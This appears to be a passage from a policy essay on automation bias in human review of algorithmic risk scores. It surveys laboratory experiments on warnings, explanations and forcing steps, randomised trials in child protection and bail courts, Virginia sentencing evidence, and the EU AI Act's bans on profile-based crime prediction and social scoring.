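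Yet hotline workers have the same reason to be cautious, since missing an abused child is a far more visible error than making an unnecessary visit. This may be why they corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high. Fear of blame could therefore explain the direction of many overrides in both places, but it explains less well why one group of officials narrowed a racial gap and the other mostly did not.

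Judges also sometimes err on the side of leniency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland, where clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. There are only a few studies of each setting, from a handful of places, and results from a hotline in another county might look more like those from a bail court.

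Because some judges override the tool better than others, a court could let only the good ones do so, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. Angelova and colleagues found that performance was fairly stable, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second. But even with more than three years of data, their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. A court that took away a particular judge's discretion on this evidence would be relying on an uncertain prediction about that judge.

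## Can over-reliance be prevented?

A court that cannot identify its good reviewers can still try to improve all of them. Researchers have tested warnings, appeals to responsibility, explanations, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them the score. Several of these made people follow wrong advice less often in at least one experiment, but none came close to eliminating the problem, and some benefits shrank when researchers repeated the test. Most participants were students or online workers, with the main exceptions being the clinicians in Adam's 2022 experiment on how to word advice and Jabbour's 2023 experiment on heat maps.

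### Warnings and training

A warning is meant to make people check advice they would otherwise accept. It costs almost nothing, and the EU's AI Act also relies on reviewers knowing about automation bias. In 2026 Vicente and Matute tested warnings on 175 students with their tissue-sample task, in which a supposed AI is always wrong about one kind of picture. With the AI's advice on screen, students who had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the pictures it got wrong. Those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct misjudged 20%, and those given no figure misjudged 29%.

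The gap between the two wordings could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for giving people an error rate than for any particular wording. The warned students did no worse on the pictures the AI got right, but those were so easy that people seldom got them wrong.

A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors on the misleading pictures from about 30% to 17%. When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the benefit nearly disappeared. Participants got 32% of the misleading pictures wrong with the warning and 35% without it, while people who worked without the AI got 4% wrong.

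After the AI was removed, the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from inheriting the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

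Ignorance of the AI's error rate does not seem to be the main problem, and people who know the rate still can't tell from it which cases the AI gets wrong. In the first experiment, the students who received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet these students followed its wrong advice most often.

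Warnings can also lead people to check more without deciding better. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

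Participants who had read a warning about system errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 for those who had not, but their choices were not significantly better. On average, the warned group picked 4.4 of the five best applicants for each job, while the unwarned group picked 4.1 for the first job and 4.5 for the second. The unwarned group had little room to improve, and an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

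The warned group rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. Part of that rating was based on whether people felt they had considered all the information, so it partly reflects their extra checking. Still, an agency that evaluated its training by asking staff how well they now make decisions could easily overestimate the benefit.

Training has a mixed record too. Skitka's training, described earlier, reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the number of events they missed. Employers also use bias training, which addresses reviewers' own prejudices. In the 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a five-minute implicit-association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with high or low status. Taking it increased the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for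 high-paid jobs by about 13%, and reduced the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs by about the same amount.

The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant interaction between the timing of the test and the AI's advice. The test may therefore have made people's own choices less stereotyped without reducing their reliance on a biased tool.

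### Making the reviewer responsible

The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. A third group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the other groups, but they did not check significantly more than people without the instruction or make better choices.

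Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people decide better when they have to explain how they decided than when they answer only for the outcome. That fits their own experiment poorly, since they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that this instruction may have added little because people in a laboratory already expect to be evaluated. A caseworker whose files nobody reads might respond more strongly to the same instruction.

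Rewards may reduce over-reliance more than reminders do. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* describes University of Pennsylvania research on people who let AI do their reasoning. According to Shimabukuro (2026), financial incentives raised the rate at which participants overrode faulty answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, participants were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. A small bonus made no meaningful difference in Beck's experiment on emissions figures, so the effect may depend on the size of the reward or on the feedback.

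Courts could not easily reward judges for accuracy the way experimenters reward participants. An experimenter knows the right answer and can pay for it immediately, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Judges rewarded only for avoiding visible mistakes would have a reason to jail more people, because only mistaken releases become visible.

### Why explanations can increase trust in wrong advice

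Explaining a score does not reliably help a reviewer spot a bad reason behind it. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps showing the areas a biased model had relied on gave clinicians little or no protection. Results from other studies conflict on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

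An explanation usually gives reasons for the tool's answer and none against it. Suppose a bail tool rates a defendant as high-risk and lists two missed court dates and a pending charge. Both facts are true and relevant, but the tool would list the same reasons for another defendant with the same record who was going to appear in court, so they cannot help the judge tell the two apart. The reasons still make the score look better supported, and if the judge treats them as a sign of accuracy, she will trust the score more whether or not it is right.

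*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult. Explanations should also help when they make an answer easy to check. For example, an explanation of a risk score might name the exact conviction that raised it, so that a clerk could quickly see if the conviction belonged to someone else, although the clerk still could not check the forecast itself.

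Leaving out part of the explanation may also help, because the user has to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) by asking 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, however, people had all the information they needed to check the answer.

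### Asking for a judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once, while others had to give their own answer, wait, or ask before seeing it. Another group worked without AI.

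When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing step. The table shows how often each group identified the right ingredient. The middle row can be estimated from the other two, since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

| Right ingredient identified | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
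|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing step more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, but they still did far worse than those who had never seen the AI, and their overall performance did not change significantly. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding thinking got significantly better at the full task of choosing both ingredients, though others also got better at spotting the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

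Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an agency lets staff choose the design they like most, they may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

In an experiment that Agudo and colleagues reported in 2024, 150 people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, some before seeing a supposed AI's assessment and others after. In the case where the assessment contradicted the statements, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their judgement. Only 43% of them were right at that stage, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment first.

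A second experiment, with 260 people, produced similar results and clearer evidence. Few participants in either experiment fully agreed with the wrong assessment. Many apparently moved part of the way toward it, for example by calling the probability of guilt "medium" when the statements pointed clearly to innocence. Counting only complete agreement with a tool would miss this influence.

Agudo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk in which judging first worked better. The most accurate group made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's prediction, then revised it.

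However, making a judgement before seeing a biased score can make the score more persuasive. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own judgement. An official who already suspects someone because of a stereotype may treat a biased score as independent confirmation.

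*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's answer, and proposes helping people test their own hypotheses instead. Agudo and colleagues would have the human decide first and the AI give a second opinion, with another person or a committee examining any disagreement. Recording the first judgement would at least show when a score had changed it. But the extra reviewer would cost money and might also defer to the tool.

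### Rejecting good advice along with the bad

A measure that makes people more sceptical can make them reject right and wrong scores alike. To know whether it helped, an agency has to measure both. Let *q* be the share of advice that is wrong, *g* the rise in correct decisions when the advice is wrong, and *l* the fall when it is right. Overall accuracy improves only if

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*.

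In Buçinca's experiment, the advice was wrong 25% of the time (*q*). The forcing step gained 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong (*g*) and lost about 5 when it was right (*l*). Weighted by how often each case occurred, that is a gain of about 4.8 points and a loss of about 3.8. If the step had the same effects with a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time, it would gain 1.9 points and lose 4.5, so it would do more harm than good.

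Overall accuracy can also hide a change in who bears the mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong for 10% of people in group A and 40% in group B. With the same effects, decisions about group A would become 2.6 points less accurate, and decisions about group B 4.6 points more accurate. An agency concerned about disparity might accept that exchange, but it would not see it if it reported only overall accuracy, or only how often staff now reject wrong scores.

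The softly worded flags in Adam's experiment had a similar cost, since laypeople also made little use of the unbiased ones.

### Flagging or withholding doubtful scores

More selective scepticism would avoid much of this problem. A tool could show fairly certain predictions normally and treat only the uncertain ones differently. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to do this. With selective abstention, the tool withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides alone. With selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow flag that marks it as uncertain.

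They measure uncertainty with entropy. If *p* is the estimated probability of an outcome, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a risk estimate measures its uncertainty. It is 0 when the tool is certain and 1 when the estimate is 50%. The agency chooses a threshold above which an estimate counts as doubtful. A threshold of 0.9, for example, would mark every estimate between about 32% and 68% as doubtful.

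Both methods can treat groups unequally. A lender may have few or incomplete records for people whom banks turned away in the past, so the model's predictions for them will more often be uncertain. Under abstention, these applicants would more often wait for a manual review and depend on one loan officer's judgment, while others got a quick, consistent answer. The officer also can't predict any better than the model whether an applicant will repay.

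Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags on legal grounds, partly because the official keeps access to the prediction. They are unsure whether flags improve decisions, because people struggle to interpret uncertainty and may ignore the flag or dismiss a useful score.

Neither method addresses label bias. A tool may correctly estimate that someone in a heavily policed area has a 90% chance of being arrested again, and show the score without a flag, even though the score overstates that person's risk of offending.

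### Workload and the cost of disagreeing

Many warnings and pauses work only if the reviewer has time to act on them. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that forcing measures can worsen automation bias, including through "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. An agency that adds a pause to every case without reducing the caseload could produce the same reaction.

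Disagreeing with a score also takes work. If a caseworker must spend 20 minutes justifying each override but no time justifying agreement, overriding six of the day's 20 scores would take two hours. In Beck's 2025 experiment, requiring people to type in a corrected figure made them reject fewer figures. An agency could make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason whether staff accept or override a score, though they might soon start pasting in the same sentence.

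It is uncertain how much these changes would help in a real office. An agency could test this by giving a random group of caseworkers fewer files for several months, then comparing how many wrong and right scores they and the other caseworkers rejected. To tell which scores were wrong, it would need independently checked outcomes for both groups, which are easier to get for benefit payments than for bail.

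### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Even a rested, well-trained reviewer must check a tool that the agency adopted because it predicts better than the reviewer does, a problem Bainbridge called an irony of automation.

A simple example shows how hard such checking is. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an official in 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 38 cases, and the tool will be right in 24 of these and the official in 14. If the official overrides the tool at every disagreement, accuracy falls from 80 to 70. Review improves accuracy only if the official's overrides are right more often than wrong, but the 14 cases may feel to the official just like the other 24. If the tool were right in 90 cases, the official would be right in only 7 of 34 disagreements. A better tool leaves fewer mistakes to find and makes each override more likely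 to be wrong.

Warnings and pauses do little about this. In the earlier formula for human review, they can reduce *r*, the share of false flags that officials approve unexamined. They do not necessarily raise *c*, the share of examined false flags that officials catch, because more suspicious officials still have the same evidence.

The objection fails when the official has such evidence. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases the official knows an important fact that the tool lacks, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed court date. The tool is right in five of those 10 cases and the official in nine. If the official overrides the tool only in those cases, the number of correct predictions rises from 80 to 84, even though the official is generally a worse predictor than the tool. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had this kind of advantage because they had heard the calls themselves.

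It can also fail when the tool is better on average but worse for a particular group, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a clerk can notice a wrong date of birth without being able to predict crime. These exceptions suggest giving reviewers specific things to check instead of asking for a general second opinion. A general second opinion can sometimes work, as it did for the bail judges who beat their algorithm, but most of their colleagues did worse.

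Bainbridge also warned that people who only monitor a system lose the skills they need to take over from it. The hotline workers had learned their job before the tool arrived, but staff who start with a score on the screen may never learn to decide cases without one. An agency could preserve those skills by having staff decide a random share of cases without the score, which would also let it test whether the score improves their decisions.

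## Are decisions fairer with a score than without one?

A few agencies have tested this by showing staff a score in some cases and withholding it in others. Their results are directly relevant to a ban, which would remove the score but leave the same officials making decisions. Even a biased tool that staff follow too readily can make decisions fairer if the staff were more biased without it, but it can also make them less fair. The laboratory experiments are a poor guide to which will happen, because many of their participants treated groups evenly when they had no advice, and real officials may not.

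When officials partly rely on a tool, the gap between groups can be smaller or larger than either would produce alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials working alone investigate 40% of families in group A and 30% in group B, a gap of 10 points, and that the tool used alone would produce a gap of 15. If the officials overestimate the risk in group A families with short records, and the tool overestimates it in those with long records, each can offset the other's errors and the gap might fall to 5. If officials trust the tool only when it confirms what they already think, the gap might grow to 20.

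### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills report the most detailed trial in *Better Together?* (latest version February 2026). It ran for 17 months in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers went through new reports of abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. After someone read a report aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For families randomly assigned to it, the screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20, which reflected the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. For the other families, it showed no score. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again.

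Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills followed the children through statewide hospital records. These records are a better measure than the agency's own files, which partly reflect whom the agency chose to investigate.

Children whose families had been assigned to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per hundred children rather than 17. An earlier draft gave the reduction as 29%. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index, combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components fell. Visits with a confirmed diagnosis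 of maltreatment were too rare to test, and the tool had no detectable effect on how often people reported the children again.

The agency investigated about 30% of the children with or without the tool, so the benefit apparently came from choosing different children to investigate.

### How the workers used the score

Children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low ones, and showing workers the score hardly changed that. This rules out the obvious explanation, that workers sent investigators to the children with high scores.

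There were good reasons for this. The tool summarised a family's history but did not take the new allegation into account. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no record, and forbids one when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, however long the record is. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another visit might have added little.

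Yet the workers chose better when they saw the score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose scores they had seen went on to have fewer of the hospital visits in the index. Among the children they sent for investigation, investigators found injuries in about 11% when the workers had seen the score and 6% when the workers had not. The investigators normally did not see the score, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in the first group.

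Grimon and Mills think the score drew attention to facts it did not contain. Teams that saw it wrote slightly more often about siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes recorded some uncertainty. Because the score sums up years of files, it may have left workers more time to think about the call. Perhaps any reminder of the family's history would have had the same effect. In about a tenth of the cases assigned to the tool, a fault kept the score from appearing, and those children did no better than children in cases without the tool. But there were too few of them to rule out a benefit as large as the study's main estimate.

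The trial is evidence against banning every tool of this type, because a score helped vulnerable children in a real office. But it cannot show that over-reliance is harmless, because these workers seem not to have over-relied on the score. The tool's designers had deliberately left the staff to assess the current allegation, and had trained them on examples where following the score would be a mistake. An office that used the same software without the training might get a different result.

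Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have fared no better than they did with workers who saw the score. The rule would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers chose by themselves.

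### How precise is the finding on race?

Without the tool, the workers were about 19 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with the same score. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points, and it almost disappeared with the tool. Taken at face value, these results show an algorithm correcting the workers' racial bias.

However, this result rests on very few children. Only 170 of the 4,681 were Black, and dividing them by score and by access to the tool leaves groups as small as 23. The table gives the estimated change in the gap under several methods, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

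| Children compared | Change in the gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | −13 | −34 to +8 |
| Below-median scores, main method | −40 | −75 to −5 |
| Below-median scores, leaving out children of unknown race | −42 | −78 to −7 |
| Below-median scores, adding race from hospital records | −22 | −54 to +10 |
| Bottom of the scale, method registered in advance | −23 | −63 to +16 |

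All five estimates point to a smaller gap, but three of the five intervals also include a wider one. One of those three comes from the method that Grimon and Mills had committed to before the trial. The tool probably reduced the disparity in this county, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

The trial found no sign that the smaller gap left Black children in danger, but it included so few children that it could easily have missed such harm. In the tool's favour, if the agency removed Black children from their homes too readily in the past, a model trained on removals would tend to overstate their risk, so a Black child who still got a low score was probably safer than other children with the same score.

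The effect on harm is even less certain. The gap in the hospital index between Black children and others shrank by an estimated 62%, but chance alone could easily produce a change that large (p = 0.55). Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence that disparities in harm had narrowed, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how their software handled the test. They now say the reductions are not distinguishable from zero.

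### Northampton County and other offices

A second randomised trial had a more conventional result, in that staff moved towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Those who saw a score alongside the usual records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so the children seem to have benefited.

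Fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, though. A child in foster care spends less time with the family that someone might report, so the placements could explain some of the drop in reports. Placement also has downsides for a child that a count of reports doesn't measure.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. As in the college admissions experiment, that may be less reassuring than the size of the trial suggests. Suppose 1,000 of 4,752 referrals concerned Black children and the rest white children, that supervisors saw the score in half of each group, and that they took some action in 30% of cases. (The racial mix and the rate of action are invented.) The standard error of the change in the racial gap would be

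√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 500 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,876) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points. Even if the gap in the sample had not changed at all, the 95% interval would run from a narrowing of 6 points to a widening of 6. A county could call that "no evidence of harm" and still be taking action against dozens more Black children each year. The same interval leaves equal room for an improvement.

Other studies in child protection suggest smaller effects. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a technical accident in a large western county, where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations, access to the score led to somewhat fewer investigations of low-risk families and steered some others to a gentler type. It made no difference for families at higher risk,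 and the effects faded over time. Vaithianathan leads the team that develops many of these tools, so a sceptic would have expected the study to report larger and more lasting effects.

Recordings of such meetings help explain why the effects can be small. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which had a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. When staff respond to scores this way, a tool's bias will have little effect on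 their decisions, but the tool will also be of little benefit to them.

The wider evidence on disparities is mixed. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined the introduction of the tool in Allegheny County, where call workers often overrode it. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the 2023 version of that study found smaller gaps between Black and white children in investigations, opened cases and removals from home. They also cite two other studies. In one, disparities fell in some counties of a state, while other counties investigated more poor families. In the other, which covered 121 counties, racial gaps narrowed but interventions in low-income families may have increased. A tool can apparently reduce one disparity while increasing another, so an agency that monitors only race could miss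 harm to poor families.

### Sentencing in Virginia

The evidence from courts is less favourable. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, mainly so that low-risk offenders could avoid prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared the sentences of offenders eligible and ineligible for a score, before and after the change.

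The scores clearly affected sentencing. Offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were nearly identical, so the recommendation must explain most of the difference. Judges still used their discretion, and gave an alternative to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for one.

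Overall, however, the state gained little. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and these changes cancelled out, so the incarceration rate stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

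Part of the reason is age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants, but it also gave up some of the accuracy that was supposed to justify the tool. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that would be fairer depends on the purpose of sentencing, which no empirical trial can determine.

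The study found no effect on racial disparity across the state as a whole, although its estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. But judges varied in how much attention they paid to the score. In the courts where a low-risk rating made the most difference, racial disparity increased after the tool arrived, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

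This is the most direct field evidence for the worry behind a ban, because disparity rose where judges seem to have relied on the score most, and selective leniency made it worse. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody assigned judges to rely on the score and the courts where they did may have differed in other ways. The finding also shows that a statewide average can look reassuring even when a tool does harm in some courts.

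In Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for this group fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency, as Kentucky's bail recommendations may have done. The New York bail simulation left judges out, so it could not have shown a reaction like this.

### The Public Safety Assessment trial

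Virginia's judges all got the tool at once, so Stevenson and Doleac had to reconstruct a comparison group. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers created one by withholding the Public Safety Assessment from the judge in randomly selected cases. Imai and co-authors reported early data from this trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. It may have widened the gap between the sexes by making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. It seemed to have little effect on racial differences. The trial evaluated only one judge, so its results could reflect that judge's habits as much as the tool's effect.

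A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined whether the judge's decisions had become more accurate. Bail records don't show how people the judge treated more strictly would have behaved if released without cash bail, but random assignment offers a way around this gap. Suppose the judge sees the score for 100 defendants and releases 80 without cash bail, of whom 12 miss court or are arrested again. For another 100, the judge doesn't see the score and releases 75 without cash bail, of whom 10 miss court or are arrested again. Because the groups are chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. The judge releases 68 such people with the score and 65 without it, so the score spares about three people needless bail, even though nobody knows how many face it in total. It also leads to two more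 mistaken releases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

In the real data, the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the tool every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own, with or without the score. The 2024 version of the analysis also found that the tool recommended needless cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. These results weaken the case for replacing this judge with this tool, but they give little support to the claim that showing the score made bail less fair. A supporter of a ban could reply that a tool with biased recommendations and no measurable benefit is not worth keeping. That seems right if the results are the same for other judges.

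### What these trials cannot measure

Each of these studies compares decisions, so none measures harm from being scored at all. In the Colorado trial, the software scored every family and hid half of the scores, so any loss of privacy was the same in both groups. Families the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers in Allegheny County are not allowed to know the scores, so they can't be sure what part the algorithm played. Someone who thinks it is wrong for the state to rank parents in secret can reasonably still think so even though injuries fell by a fifth.

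The trials are also short compared with how long a tool may stay in use. In Colorado, the same workers decided cases with and without the score, often on the same morning. If using it had gradually worsened their judgement, they would have done worse on both kinds of case, and the comparison might not have shown the harm. If it had taught them to read a family's history better, the trial would have understated the benefit. Grimon and Mills found no sign of learning during the trial, but 17 months is too short to show what happens once most of the staff have never worked without a score. The fading effects in Virginia and in the western county suggest that a tool's influence can weaken as workers get used to it. In a busier office, or one whose managers question every override, its influence might grow instead.

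Agencies that agree to a randomised trial of a risk score are probably not typical, because they have researchers watching them and have accepted that the score might fail.

Trials are harder to interpret in fraud detection and policing, because the investigators who see the scores also produce the outcome. In Colorado, hospital staff recorded a child's injury whether or not a social worker had seen a score. But a fraud investigator who knows that a claimant scored 19 may look longer, find more, and be quicker to call an honest mistake a lie. The results would then overstate how much fraud the tool catches, because the score would have influenced what was counted as fraud. Researchers could still usefully count how many people in each group were investigated, but they could not tell whether the difference was justified. Auditors who had not seen the scores could fix much of this by rechecking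 a random sample of claims from both arms of the trial.

Police have nothing like a claim that can be rechecked. Arrests tend to rise wherever a score sends more officers, so a trial that counted arrests could make almost any score look successful. Victim surveys do not depend on where officers patrol, so they could show whether crime had fallen. But they rarely identify who committed the crimes, so even a well-run trial might show that a neighbourhood had become safer without showing whether the police had stopped the right people.

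## What the law bars, and when human involvement exempts a tool

Lawmakers rarely wait for trials like these before allowing a tool. Many use a simpler safeguard that applies only when no human takes part in the decision, or only when the human involved relies too heavily on the score. An agency can then avoid the rule by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer catches no errors. Other rules restrict a tool regardless of how many people check its output. The European Union has the most detailed set of these rules.

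### The EU ban on predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(d) bars AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if they base the prediction solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025.

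"Solely" here describes what the prediction is based on, not who makes the final decision. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Having an officer approve each prediction would not make that system legal. A tool may support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police suspect two people of planning a robbery because both discussed buying guns in online chat groups, they could use software to analyse the suspects' movements.

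As written, this is much stricter than requiring a human in the loop, but the Commission applies the exception generously. Its examples of permitted systems include a risk tool, trained on criminal histories and factors such as age group, income and employment, that helps a judge decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. A European court could therefore use something much like the PSA. The reasoning seems strained, because the verifiable facts connect the defendant to the crime already charged, while the tool predicts a future crime. Two people facing the same charge on the same evidence could get different scores because one has a job. The guidelines do not bind judges, so a court could read the exception more narrowly.

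Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but none had announced any action by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Dutch officials did act against OxRec, which the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. After an investigation found that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law, the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it, the Forum reports. The Commission's guidelines had cited a validation study of OxRec as an example of what such systems can offer.

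### Places, minor offences and benefits

Article 5(1)(d) does not mention predictions about places. The Commission treats them as outside the ban because they do not in principle assess an individual. Software such as PredPol therefore remains legal under this rule. If a system uses a neighbourhood's score to rate someone who lives there, the Commission counts that as a prediction about a person. Police can avoid this by having the software mark the streets and letting an officer decide who looks suspicious there. Residents may then face extra stops without having been scored individually.

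The ban also excludes national security, as well as administrative offences such as minor traffic violations and many tax irregularities. An agency that treats false benefit claims as administrative matters might therefore fall outside the ban, although EU judges can disregard how a country classifies an offence.

Article 5(1)(c), the ban on "social scoring", may instead cover some risk-scoring tools used for welfare benefits. It applies to scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated part of life. Having a human review the score does not exempt a tool from this ban. In the Commission's reading, the score must play "a sufficiently important role in the final decision", but it need not be the only cause of the treatment. One example of a prohibited practice is a welfare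 agency estimating fraud risk partly from the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

The Commission counts selection for extra inspections as unfavourable treatment, which fits Amnesty's argument that selection itself can do harm. But the Commission also accepts that agencies may predict fraud from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. A tool that used only such data could still flag one group far more often than another, and a claimant would then have to rely on discrimination law or the disproportionality test.

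### A duty to be aware of automation bias

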